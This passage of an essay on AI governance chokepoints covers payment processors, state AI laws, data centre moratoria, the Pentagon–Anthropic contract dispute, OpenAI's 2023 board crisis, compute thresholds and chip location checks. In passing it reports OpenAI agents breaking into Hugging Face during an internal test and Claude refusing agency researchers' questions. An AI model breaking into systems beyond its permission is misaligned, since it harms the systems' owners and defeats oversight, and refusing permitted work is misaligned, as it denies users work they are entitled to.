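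Other payments go through middlemen. A7, a Russian payment network, claimed to handle about 13% of Russia's foreign trade transactions in 2025, according to UNN's *The United States imposed sanctions on Russia’s A7 payment system* (2026). LB.ua's *Розвідка опублікувала інформацію про 14 фінустанов які допомагають РФ обходити санкції* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence says one Russian bank makes foreign payments through CIPS and a bank in Kazakhstan. These routes are slow, expensive and sometimes illegal, but they have let Russia keep buying parts for weapons.

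Western governments have responded by closing one route after another. The EU's 21st sanctions package brought the number of Russian banks under full restrictions to 94, about half the sector, according to the Ukrainian site Censor.net. It also penalised a Chinese bank that still used Russia's card system, and lifted sanctions on a bank in Azerbaijan that had cut all its links with Russian systems. *The EU Will Disconnect Another 60 Russian Banks from SWIFT* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed disconnecting another 60 banks from SWIFT on 23 November 2026. All 27 member states would have to agree.

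The EU left Gazprombank out of its 21st sanctions package because some trade with Russia is still legal and buyers need a way to pay for it. After more than four years of sanctions, Russia can still make foreign payments, though at a higher cost, and it has not given up its war in Ukraine.

### Card companies and processors

A shop that accepts cards usually has a contract with a payment processor, such as Stripe. The processor works with a bank that collects the money, and that bank belongs to a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. The network can fine the bank if a shop breaks the network's rules, so the bank passes the rules on to the processor, which writes them into its contract with the shop. These contracts usually let the processor end them at short notice without giving the shop a hearing.

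A lawful business can lose the ability to take payments without a court ever considering its case. In January 2024 Stripe added "fetish services" to the businesses it would not serve. Soon afterwards it dropped WishTender, a wish-list site that dominatrixes used, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Cuts Off Platform Used by Dominatrixes*. WishTender found another provider, as might be expected where many processors compete. But the processors all depend on the same few card networks, so a business that breaks a network's rules has almost no alternative.

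Governments have also tried to use this power. In Operation Choke Point, which began in 2013, the US Justice Department sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors, looking for those that helped fraudulent merchants take money from people's accounts. Four Oaks, a small bank in North Carolina, paid $1.2 million over payments it had handled for online lenders. A bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had published a list of types of merchant it associated with higher risk, including gun and ammunition sellers, payday lenders and pornography businesses, all of which can be legal.

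Lawful payday lenders complained that their banks were dropping them, and Republicans in Congress accused the government of shutting down industries it disliked. Internal reviews at the Justice Department and the FDIC did not find that officials had improperly targeted lawful businesses. But a bank that received a subpoena or read the FDIC's list could have dropped lawful customers without being told to. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in August 2017 that the operation was over.

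In July 2025 an Australian campaign group, Collective Shout, asked payment companies to stop serving game shops that sold games depicting rape and incest. Within days Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed hundreds of games. Itch.io, a smaller shop that independent developers use, hid all its adult games and books from search while it checked them, including many that did not depict rape or incest.

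Players then flooded the card companies with complaints. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that its processors had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that could damage the brand. Both statements may be true, because a network can write a vague rule and leave the processors to guess what it covers. Itch.io restored its free adult games within about a week but had to look for new processors for the paid ones. That August President Trump ordered bank regulators to stop treating a customer's reputation as a risk in itself, but Steam kept its new rule.

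### Civitai and sexual deepfakes

Civitai is a site where people share AI models that generate images, and users had made many sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025 the site banned some adult content and restricted images of real people because its card processor had asked it to. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the processor stopped serving the site anyway. Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) said this happened a day earlier than the processor had told it to expect. Users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, and Civitai said it would take cryptocurrency and bank transfers instead.

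Days later Civitai banned all models of real people. It told users that specialist payment companies would not continue talks without the ban, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In July it still had no card processor, and the rival site Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In about two months, payment firms had changed the rules at two of the best-known sites for such models, faster than most laws take effect.

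After Civitai banned models of real people, users uploaded copies to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, where reporters found about 5,000 of them in July 2025. Anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it on a home computer. The payment firms could make these models harder to find and earn money from, but they could not delete them. The restrictions may still have prevented a good deal of harm, since many people who would use a model on a popular site won't go looking for a copy. They also removed lawful adult images of people who don't exist.

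In August 2025, 47 attorneys general from US states and territories asked payment companies in a letter to refuse service to sellers of tools that make sexual deepfakes. The letter did not order the companies to do anything, but cutting off a small "nudify" site costs them almost nothing and avoids trouble with officials who can investigate them.

A processor has much more to lose by dropping a large company. Suppose it keeps 1% of the money it handles. A site with $10 million a year in card sales earns the processor $100,000, and one fine could cost more than that. A company with $10 billion in sales earns it $100 million, and a rival processor would gladly take the account. The largest AI companies also sell to businesses that can pay by bank transfer, and they have enough money from investors to survive weeks without card payments. Stripe is also a business partner of OpenAI and has helped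 it build a way to shop inside ChatGPT.

A government order could still cut a large company off from payment services. If the Treasury put a Chinese AI developer on its main sanctions list, American banks, card networks and processors would have to drop it, however much its business was worth to them. Payment firms acting on their own have much less reason to drop a large customer.

In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made huge numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, and posted them on Musk's social network X. Civitai had lost its card payments over such images, but X went on selling subscriptions. X first limited image generation on its site to paying subscribers, then brought in wider restrictions a few days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation.

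## Licences, permits, contracts and boards

A planning board or licensing office becomes a chokepoint when a rule requires its consent for a particular step, such as putting up a building. A payment firm, by contrast, is a chokepoint because businesses need its service.

### How consent becomes power

A body whose consent is required can demand only as much as the applicant would lose by going elsewhere. If the best site in the next county would cost a data centre company $40 million more, the first county can ask for concessions that cost the company up to that much, such as quieter fans or a new substation. If every county near the same power lines makes the same demands, the company has to agree or build somewhere much worse.

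What happens when the body does nothing also matters. A builder who needs a permit can't start until an official signs it, so the official can stop the project by not signing. If the law only lets a regulator sue afterwards, the project goes ahead unless somebody acts. A short-staffed agency therefore delays almost every project that needs a permit, but lets almost every project through if it has to sue to stop them.

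### When to make a private firm the gatekeeper

Legislators can also punish private firms that fail to stop other people's misconduct. The legal scholar Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such firms liable, given that they neither committed the misconduct nor were its main beneficiaries. He set four conditions:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
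2. Private gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could go to.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Catastrophic accidents at large AI developers probably meet the first condition. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its AI safety law, but the law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. A developer whose model caused thousands of deaths could not pay for the damage. The other conditions lead to different conclusions for auditors, insurers and cloud companies.

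Auditors can see internal test results that outsiders can't. But developers will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits, and an auditor who objects may be replaced by a more agreeable one. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work. The law also protects auditors through the doctrine of *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), which can prevent a company that did wrong from suing the adviser who failed to catch it. Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, argues that courts should rethink this doctrine. Good audits will also be expensive because few people can test the most advanced models.

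Insurers have a better reason to check, because they pay when something goes wrong. But a developer that can't get insurance can usually go without, so insurers fail the third condition. They also set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies. A law that made insurance compulsory, as American law does for nuclear power plants, would turn insurers into a chokepoint. Such a law might also amount to an accidental ban if no insurer would sell a policy.

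Cloud companies come closest to meeting the third condition, at least for developers that rent their computing power, because they can cut off a customer immediately and few other companies have as many chips. Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND has suggested that they screen their customers and the processes those customers run, according to an article from the United States Studies Centre. Cloud companies can easily check a customer's identity, but it is much harder to tell whether the customer is training a model to design medicines or cyberweapons, and customers expect their work to stay private. Cloud companies also invest in AI developers, and Google, which develops AI itself, would have to screen its own work.

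*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) finds that regulators already require large firms to write inspection rights into their contracts and to punish violations by the firms they deal with. This helps agencies with few staff. But if regulators design these requirements badly, large firms gain power over others without having to answer for it, as may have happened with the shops that card processors dropped.

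### State duties on the largest developers

American states have mostly relied on disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. California and New York apply their main requirements only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train AI models above a compute threshold. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California also protects employees who report dangers. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first such requirement in any state.

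Neither California nor New York requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Legislators in both states had passed stricter bills. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after agreeing amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

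The disclosure laws still have some force, because California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model. The dispute shows a weakness of the approach, since developers write the rules the state holds them to and so have a reason to keep their promises vague.

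Developers can't easily escape these duties by moving, because New York's law covers models used in the state, wherever the developer is based. To avoid the law, a developer would have to give up its customers there. The federal government is a bigger threat to the laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

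### Permits and grid connections

Towns can refuse to let data centres be built, even though they can't regulate the AI models that run in them. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reported that almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone had approved temporary bans.

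On 14 July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, told environmental officials to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. The pause can last up to a year while the state studies the data centres' effects. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, describes it as the first statewide moratorium. Less than three months earlier, Winter and Bullock (2026) had written in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that a moratorium on building data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Winter and Bullock may have meant a national ban, but local opposition was clearly moving faster than many experts expected.

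Other attempts failed. Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, twice declined to pause applications after hearing doubts about their legal authority to do so, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *The Rack Report* (2026).

On 3 November voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, voted for bans by more than three to one. The most common limit was a cap on electricity use, typically 25 megawatts, which is too little for even 20,000 AI chips. A town with this cap can still have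 an ordinary data centre, but not one large enough to train a leading model.

A large data centre also needs a connection to the electricity grid. In May 2026, data centres requesting nearly 12 gigawatts were in the New York grid operator's queue, and more than 8 gigawatts of those requests had arrived in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium* (2026). Developers often apply in several places at once, so they probably won't build all of this. The queue is mostly a bottleneck, because only new power stations and lines can clear it, whereas a council that refused a permit could vote to reverse its decision.

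Developers can respond to a refusal by building elsewhere. S&P Global quotes the view that broad moratoria push projects towards places with more predictable rules. Each new moratorium leaves developers fewer such places, which makes the existing ones more effective. But most states have no moratorium of their own, and other countries also want data centres.

The local rules also tend to help companies that built early. State law often protects projects that already have approval, and National Law Review predicts that existing data centres will face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents. A start-up that needs new capacity may suffer more than a large cloud company that already has sites.

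These votes were mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Towns have leverage over those matters because a developer can offer to pay for its own power supply or use less water. They have almost no leverage over the safety of AI models, because a council cannot check whether a developer's models are safe and, once it has approved the building, has little influence over what runs inside.

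### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. Each side of a contract needs the other's consent, and in 2026 both the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic tried to use this as leverage. Most of what follows comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits in Anthropic's favour.

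American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

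The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any veto over military operations. One official said that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the military to call them in real time to ask for exceptions. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military contracts, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. A court later pointed out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that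 no military contractor could do any business with it.

Hegseth's order resembled a secondary sanction because it used access to military contracts to separate Anthropic from customers that had no part in the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

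The Pentagon depended more on Anthropic in February than it did by May. Claude had been the only AI model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that eight other companies had agreed to "lawful operational use" on classified networks by 1 May. Anthropic could also manage without the Pentagon. It raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). With good alternatives available to both sides, the Pentagon changed suppliers and Anthropic kept its two restrictions.

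The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. It also found that the law Hegseth relied on was about sabotage by an adversary and did not let him bar contractors from doing unrelated business with a supplier. As evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, the judge cited an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Anthropic a day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a contract.

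On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a separate designation under another law, by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), that law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show bad intent. The majority thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. The California judge had given the same kind of incident little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought this law required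 malicious intent too.

For now, contractors can't use Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts that include the ban, but can use them in the rest of their business. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this in November, but Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

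The ruling may influence other suppliers more than it influences Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government can now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms of use conflict with its needs. A company that depends on military contracts has much worse alternatives than Anthropic had and will probably accept whatever terms the Pentagon offers.

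### Five days at OpenAI

A company's board can have the clearest legal authority of anyone involved and still fail to get its way. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a duty to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to the company but had no seat on the board.

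In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: the chief executive, Sam Altman, the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chair. They gave little public explanation except that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft heard the news only shortly before everyone else, and Brockman resigned the same day.

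Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night the board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them, according to the letter. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, with D'Angelo as the only member left from the old one.

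Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled the decision. But the board controlled only the legal entity, and the staff who made that entity valuable could leave. They had an offer to do similar work with the same colleagues and boss. Staying also looked less attractive, because many of them had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal at risk.

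Microsoft also had a good outside option, since it had rights to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. If the board had refused to give in, it would have been left with a company that had almost no employees.

The staff may not have carried out their threat to move to Microsoft. Business Insider later reported that many of them had not wanted to work there. The board could have refused to give in, and according to the staff's letter, directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work if the same people had continued it at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no control over them.

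The old board did win concessions from Altman, who stayed off the new board until March 2024 and accepted an outside investigation. OpenAI, summarising the findings, attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety, and said that his conduct had not required it.

Other boards would probably also struggle if staff, investors or the president wanted a chief executive back, as the president did at NVIDIA in 2026. Boards might become stronger if AI systems take over more of the research, because companies would then depend more on models and chips and less on staff who can resign.

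### Comparing the four

| Point of control | Speed | Legal durability | Precision | Ease of moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State duties on developers | Years to pass, then days to report an incident | Good, unless Congress or the courts override them | High: names the largest developers and the risks | Hard, because leaving means losing customers |
| Data centre permits | Weeks or months | Mixed: many bans are temporary, and approved projects keep their rights | Low: affects any large data centre | Easy when one town refuses, harder as more do |
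| Public contracts | Days to cancel | Uncertain: one court struck down a designation and another upheld one | High for a contract term, low for a blacklist | Easy for Anthropic, hard for a firm that lives on military contracts |
| Company board | Hours | Strong on paper, but reversed in five days | High: one chief executive | Easy for staff with another offer |

The Pentagon and the OpenAI board acted fastest, and neither got what it demanded. Acting quickly helps whoever controls a chokepoint if the target needs a long time to find an alternative, as carmakers did when they ran out of magnets. But Altman had an offer from Microsoft within three days, and Anthropic had thousands of other customers from the start.

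### Where disclosure may do more than a veto

OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Altman but did not persuade staff that they had good reason to. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that it had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If the directors had received regular independent reports and shared some of that evidence with employees, fewer might have signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

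Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance had a similar weakness, because the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Giving Anthropic a right to learn about such uses, or requiring the Pentagon to report them to Congress, might have protected Americans better than a ban Anthropic could not check. The Pentagon might have refused these terms too, but it would have struggled more to call a report to Congress a private veto.

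Disclosure can also help others act. After an incident report, a customer can cancel, an insurer can raise its premiums, and another state can pass a stricter law. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend heavily on gathering information and building expertise before they restrict AI, because early rules often fit the technology badly and are hard to undo. They cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made obsolete.

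This argument works best for harms that start small or can be repaired. It is much weaker for a sudden catastrophe, because a report 72 hours afterwards comes too late. To prevent one, a state would need a body that must approve models before developers release them, and neither California nor New York has created such a body.

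## The risks of simplifying a system to make it controllable

Governments can create new chokepoints in many places, for example by setting up an office that must approve AI models before release. They can make everyone do something in one standard way, require people to register before taking part, or merge many providers into one. These measures make an activity more legible, meaning easier for an authority to see, count and record. They also change the activity, sometimes in ways that nobody notices for decades.

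### Forests planted to be counted

The political scientist James C. Scott opened *Seeing Like a State* (1998) with the history of German forestry. In the late 18th century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted to know how much timber and firewood their forests would yield each year. This was hard to work out because old forests held trees of many species, ages and shapes.

Foresters began by counting the trees in sample plots. Crews carried boxes of coloured nails, one colour for each size of tree, and hammered a nail of the right colour into every trunk. From the nails left in the boxes, they worked out how many trees of each size the plot had, then used tables for a standard tree to convert the numbers into volumes of wood.

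The foresters then changed the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the old trees and undergrowth and planted straight rows of same-aged trees of a single species, usually Norway spruce. Inexperienced crews could look after such a forest, and one manager could forecast its harvests decades ahead.

The first plantings grew very well, partly because they drew on rich soil that the old forest had built up. The second did much worse. Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%, which became clear only after about a century. Spruce alone did not renew the soil, and stands of identical trees were more vulnerable to storms and insects. Foresters later put up nesting boxes for birds and reared ant colonies to replace what the clearing had removed. Villagers had been harmed much earlier, because the new forest offered little grazing or fodder and few medicinal plants.

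The foresters' decision may still have been financially sensible, because at an interest rate of 3%, losing a quarter of a harvest in 100 years is equivalent to losing only about 1.3% of a harvest today. But the foresters did not know about the loss, and the excellent first harvest gave them no reason to look for it.

Simplification can go wrong in several ways, which need different remedies.

### A measure that stops tracking the thing

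California's AI law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute to decide which models it covers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, uses the same threshold and would require the largest developers to publish risk frameworks and hire auditors. Both count the original training run plus any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that the developer adds later.

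Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a second company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its own model on the first model's answers. The second model may be nearly as good at many tasks, but its training used only a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold. Counting the operations used to produce the answers would add little, since a trillion words might take a few times 10²⁴. The total would pass the threshold only if it included the first company's whole training run.

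But counting the first run would also put a student who trained a tiny model on the same answers over the threshold, which would be silly. New York's legislature tried to solve this in its original RAISE Act, which covered distilled models only if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. That approach adds a second threshold, which can also go out of date.

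Gains made after the main training run cause a different problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. That training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of the original run, but o1 scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, partly because it also spends longer on each answer. A model that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations in its main run and a tenth as many for reasoning would total 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. The law would count the extra operations, but would treat every operation as adding the same amount of ability.

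Giving a model tools or letting it reason for longer when it is used adds nothing to its training compute count. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold rule imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the line between training a model and running it may become an unreliable boundary for rules.

Training-compute thresholds still cover most of the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* describes this as a temporary result of OpenAI's shift towards later stages of training. The models most likely to fall below the thresholds are the good, cheap ones released a few months after the leading models.

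Rules based on revenue and cost can miss their target in the same way. The AI Kill Switch Act, another bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

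### One faulty update, 8.5 million crashes

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to the software that protects its customers' Windows computers. The update made the software check 21 pieces of information when it had only 20, so it tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have touched. Because the software ran in the innermost part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

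CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days.

The computers that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, and the company had several large competitors, so a concentration index would not have identified it as a chokepoint. But large organisations with critical services were especially likely to use CrowdStrike, and it could update all their computers at once. Customers wanted it to have that ability because it could then block a new attack on every computer within minutes.

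Sharing a component can make failures happen together without making them more common. Suppose five hospitals in a city each have their own computer system, and each system fails one day in 100. If the failures are independent, all five systems will fail on the same day about once in 10 billion days. If the hospitals share one equally reliable system, all five lose it one day in 100. Each hospital has as many failures as before, but it can no longer send patients to the others when the system fails.

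CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. This keeps most of the benefit of central control but adds a delay, which may matter a great deal when an attack is spreading.

### Winning once or winning fifty times

A company can block a rule more easily when one office decides it than when several offices can each impose it. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of winning over any one office. If five offices can each impose the rule, the company has to win over all five, and its chance of doing so is about 0.2%. If all five must agree, the company needs to win over only one, and its chance rises to 83%. These figures assume that the offices decide independently, which real offices rarely do, but having several offices still protects a rule from lobbying only if each can act alone.

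The GAIN AI Act shows how a single decision point can help lobbyists. The bill would have given American customers the first chance to buy advanced AI chips before NVIDIA could export them. According to *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026), the Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the annual defence package, but the final version left it out after the White House resisted. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says NVIDIA spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Opponents could stop the bill without changing the Senate's mind because a few negotiators settled the final text.

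State laws are harder to stop this way. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA spoke against a 2026 Connecticut AI bill at a hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but the governor signed it. Even if CCIA had succeeded, other states could still have passed their own laws.

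A single federal law could override all state AI laws, which is partly why the industry wants one. But a single decision point is not always easy to capture. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had to vote on the ban in public, whereas negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act in private, and that difference may have mattered more than the number of people involved.

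### Australia's automated debts

Scott thought central planners tend to miss practical knowledge, which people gain by doing a job in a particular place. The economist DeLong, reviewing Scott's book, found its argument strikingly close to that of Austrian economists such as Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central office can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people.

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency automated its search for overpaid benefits in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ignored when in the year people had earned their income. The agency paid benefits according to what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The system divided the yearly figure by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half, appeared to have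 earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. The system therefore flagged this person as having undeclared income and owing money.

Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such mismatches a year, one at a time, and could ask employers for payslips. The automated system could start that many cases in a week, and people had to find old payslips themselves and prove they owed nothing.

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$721 million to about 373,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The yearly income figures were accurate, but the agency no longer had a step at which a person with some experience of casual work could see that the average made no sense.

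### Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act would let the US government see where exported AI chips are. It aims to catch chips that companies sell legally abroad and others then divert to China. Like the MATCH Act, it is due to go into this year's defence package, according to Eastland.

The bill accepts site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how the signals work. A server at a known place sends a message, and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. It could be in Malaysia but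 not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that this method also reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. It suggests using the signals as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. That would keep some of the judgement that Australia's welfare agency removed through automation, provided the government pays for enough inspectors.

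The measure tracks where a chip is, which helps detect smuggling but gives little information about who uses the chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip that has never left Malaysia, and the location check would find the chip where it should be. The November rule on foreign data centres deals with those customers separately.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but it now requires some foreign cloud companies to use its own location tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia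 expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, but NVIDIA has sold millions. If the government relied on that tool alone, it would depend on NVIDIA to check its own customers.

Whether the system could fail everywhere at once depends on what the chip does when a check fails. Under the current bill the chip only reports, so a broken server would temporarily leave the government without information but would not stop anyone's work. NVIDIA has warned against kill switches, which could let an attacker turn chips off. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids them, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch.

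Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. That would turn a reporting system into a chokepoint, and diverted chips would become useless. It would also give chips around the world a common point of failure, like CrowdStrike's update. An expired certificate or a faulty licence server could disable chips at hospitals and power companies that had done nothing wrong.

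### Identity checks on cloud customers

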